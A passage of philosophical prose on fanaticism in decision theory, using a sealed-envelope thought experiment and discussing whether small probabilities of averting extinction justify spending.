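which has no limit, although any actual result is finite. Suppose the machine has already run and the result is in a sealed envelope. Whatever number a fanatic found inside, she would give it up for a fresh run of the machine, and would sacrifice a hundred lives for the privilege. So she knows that opening the envelope will make her want to swap. Before she opens it, however, the two runs are equally good, and sacrificing a hundred lives to exchange one for the other is pointless. She is in the position that Wilkinson held against his opponents.

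If spending against extinction has a 1 in 600 chance of success, its advocates don't have to settle whether to ignore small probabilities. Fanatics will approve of the spending because of its expected value, and hardly anybody who ignores small probabilities would ignore one that large. The two groups will disagree about Bostrom's one in a hundred million, and about the one-in-a-billion chance that a sixth year of research will succeed, even if they agree on every number in the calculation.
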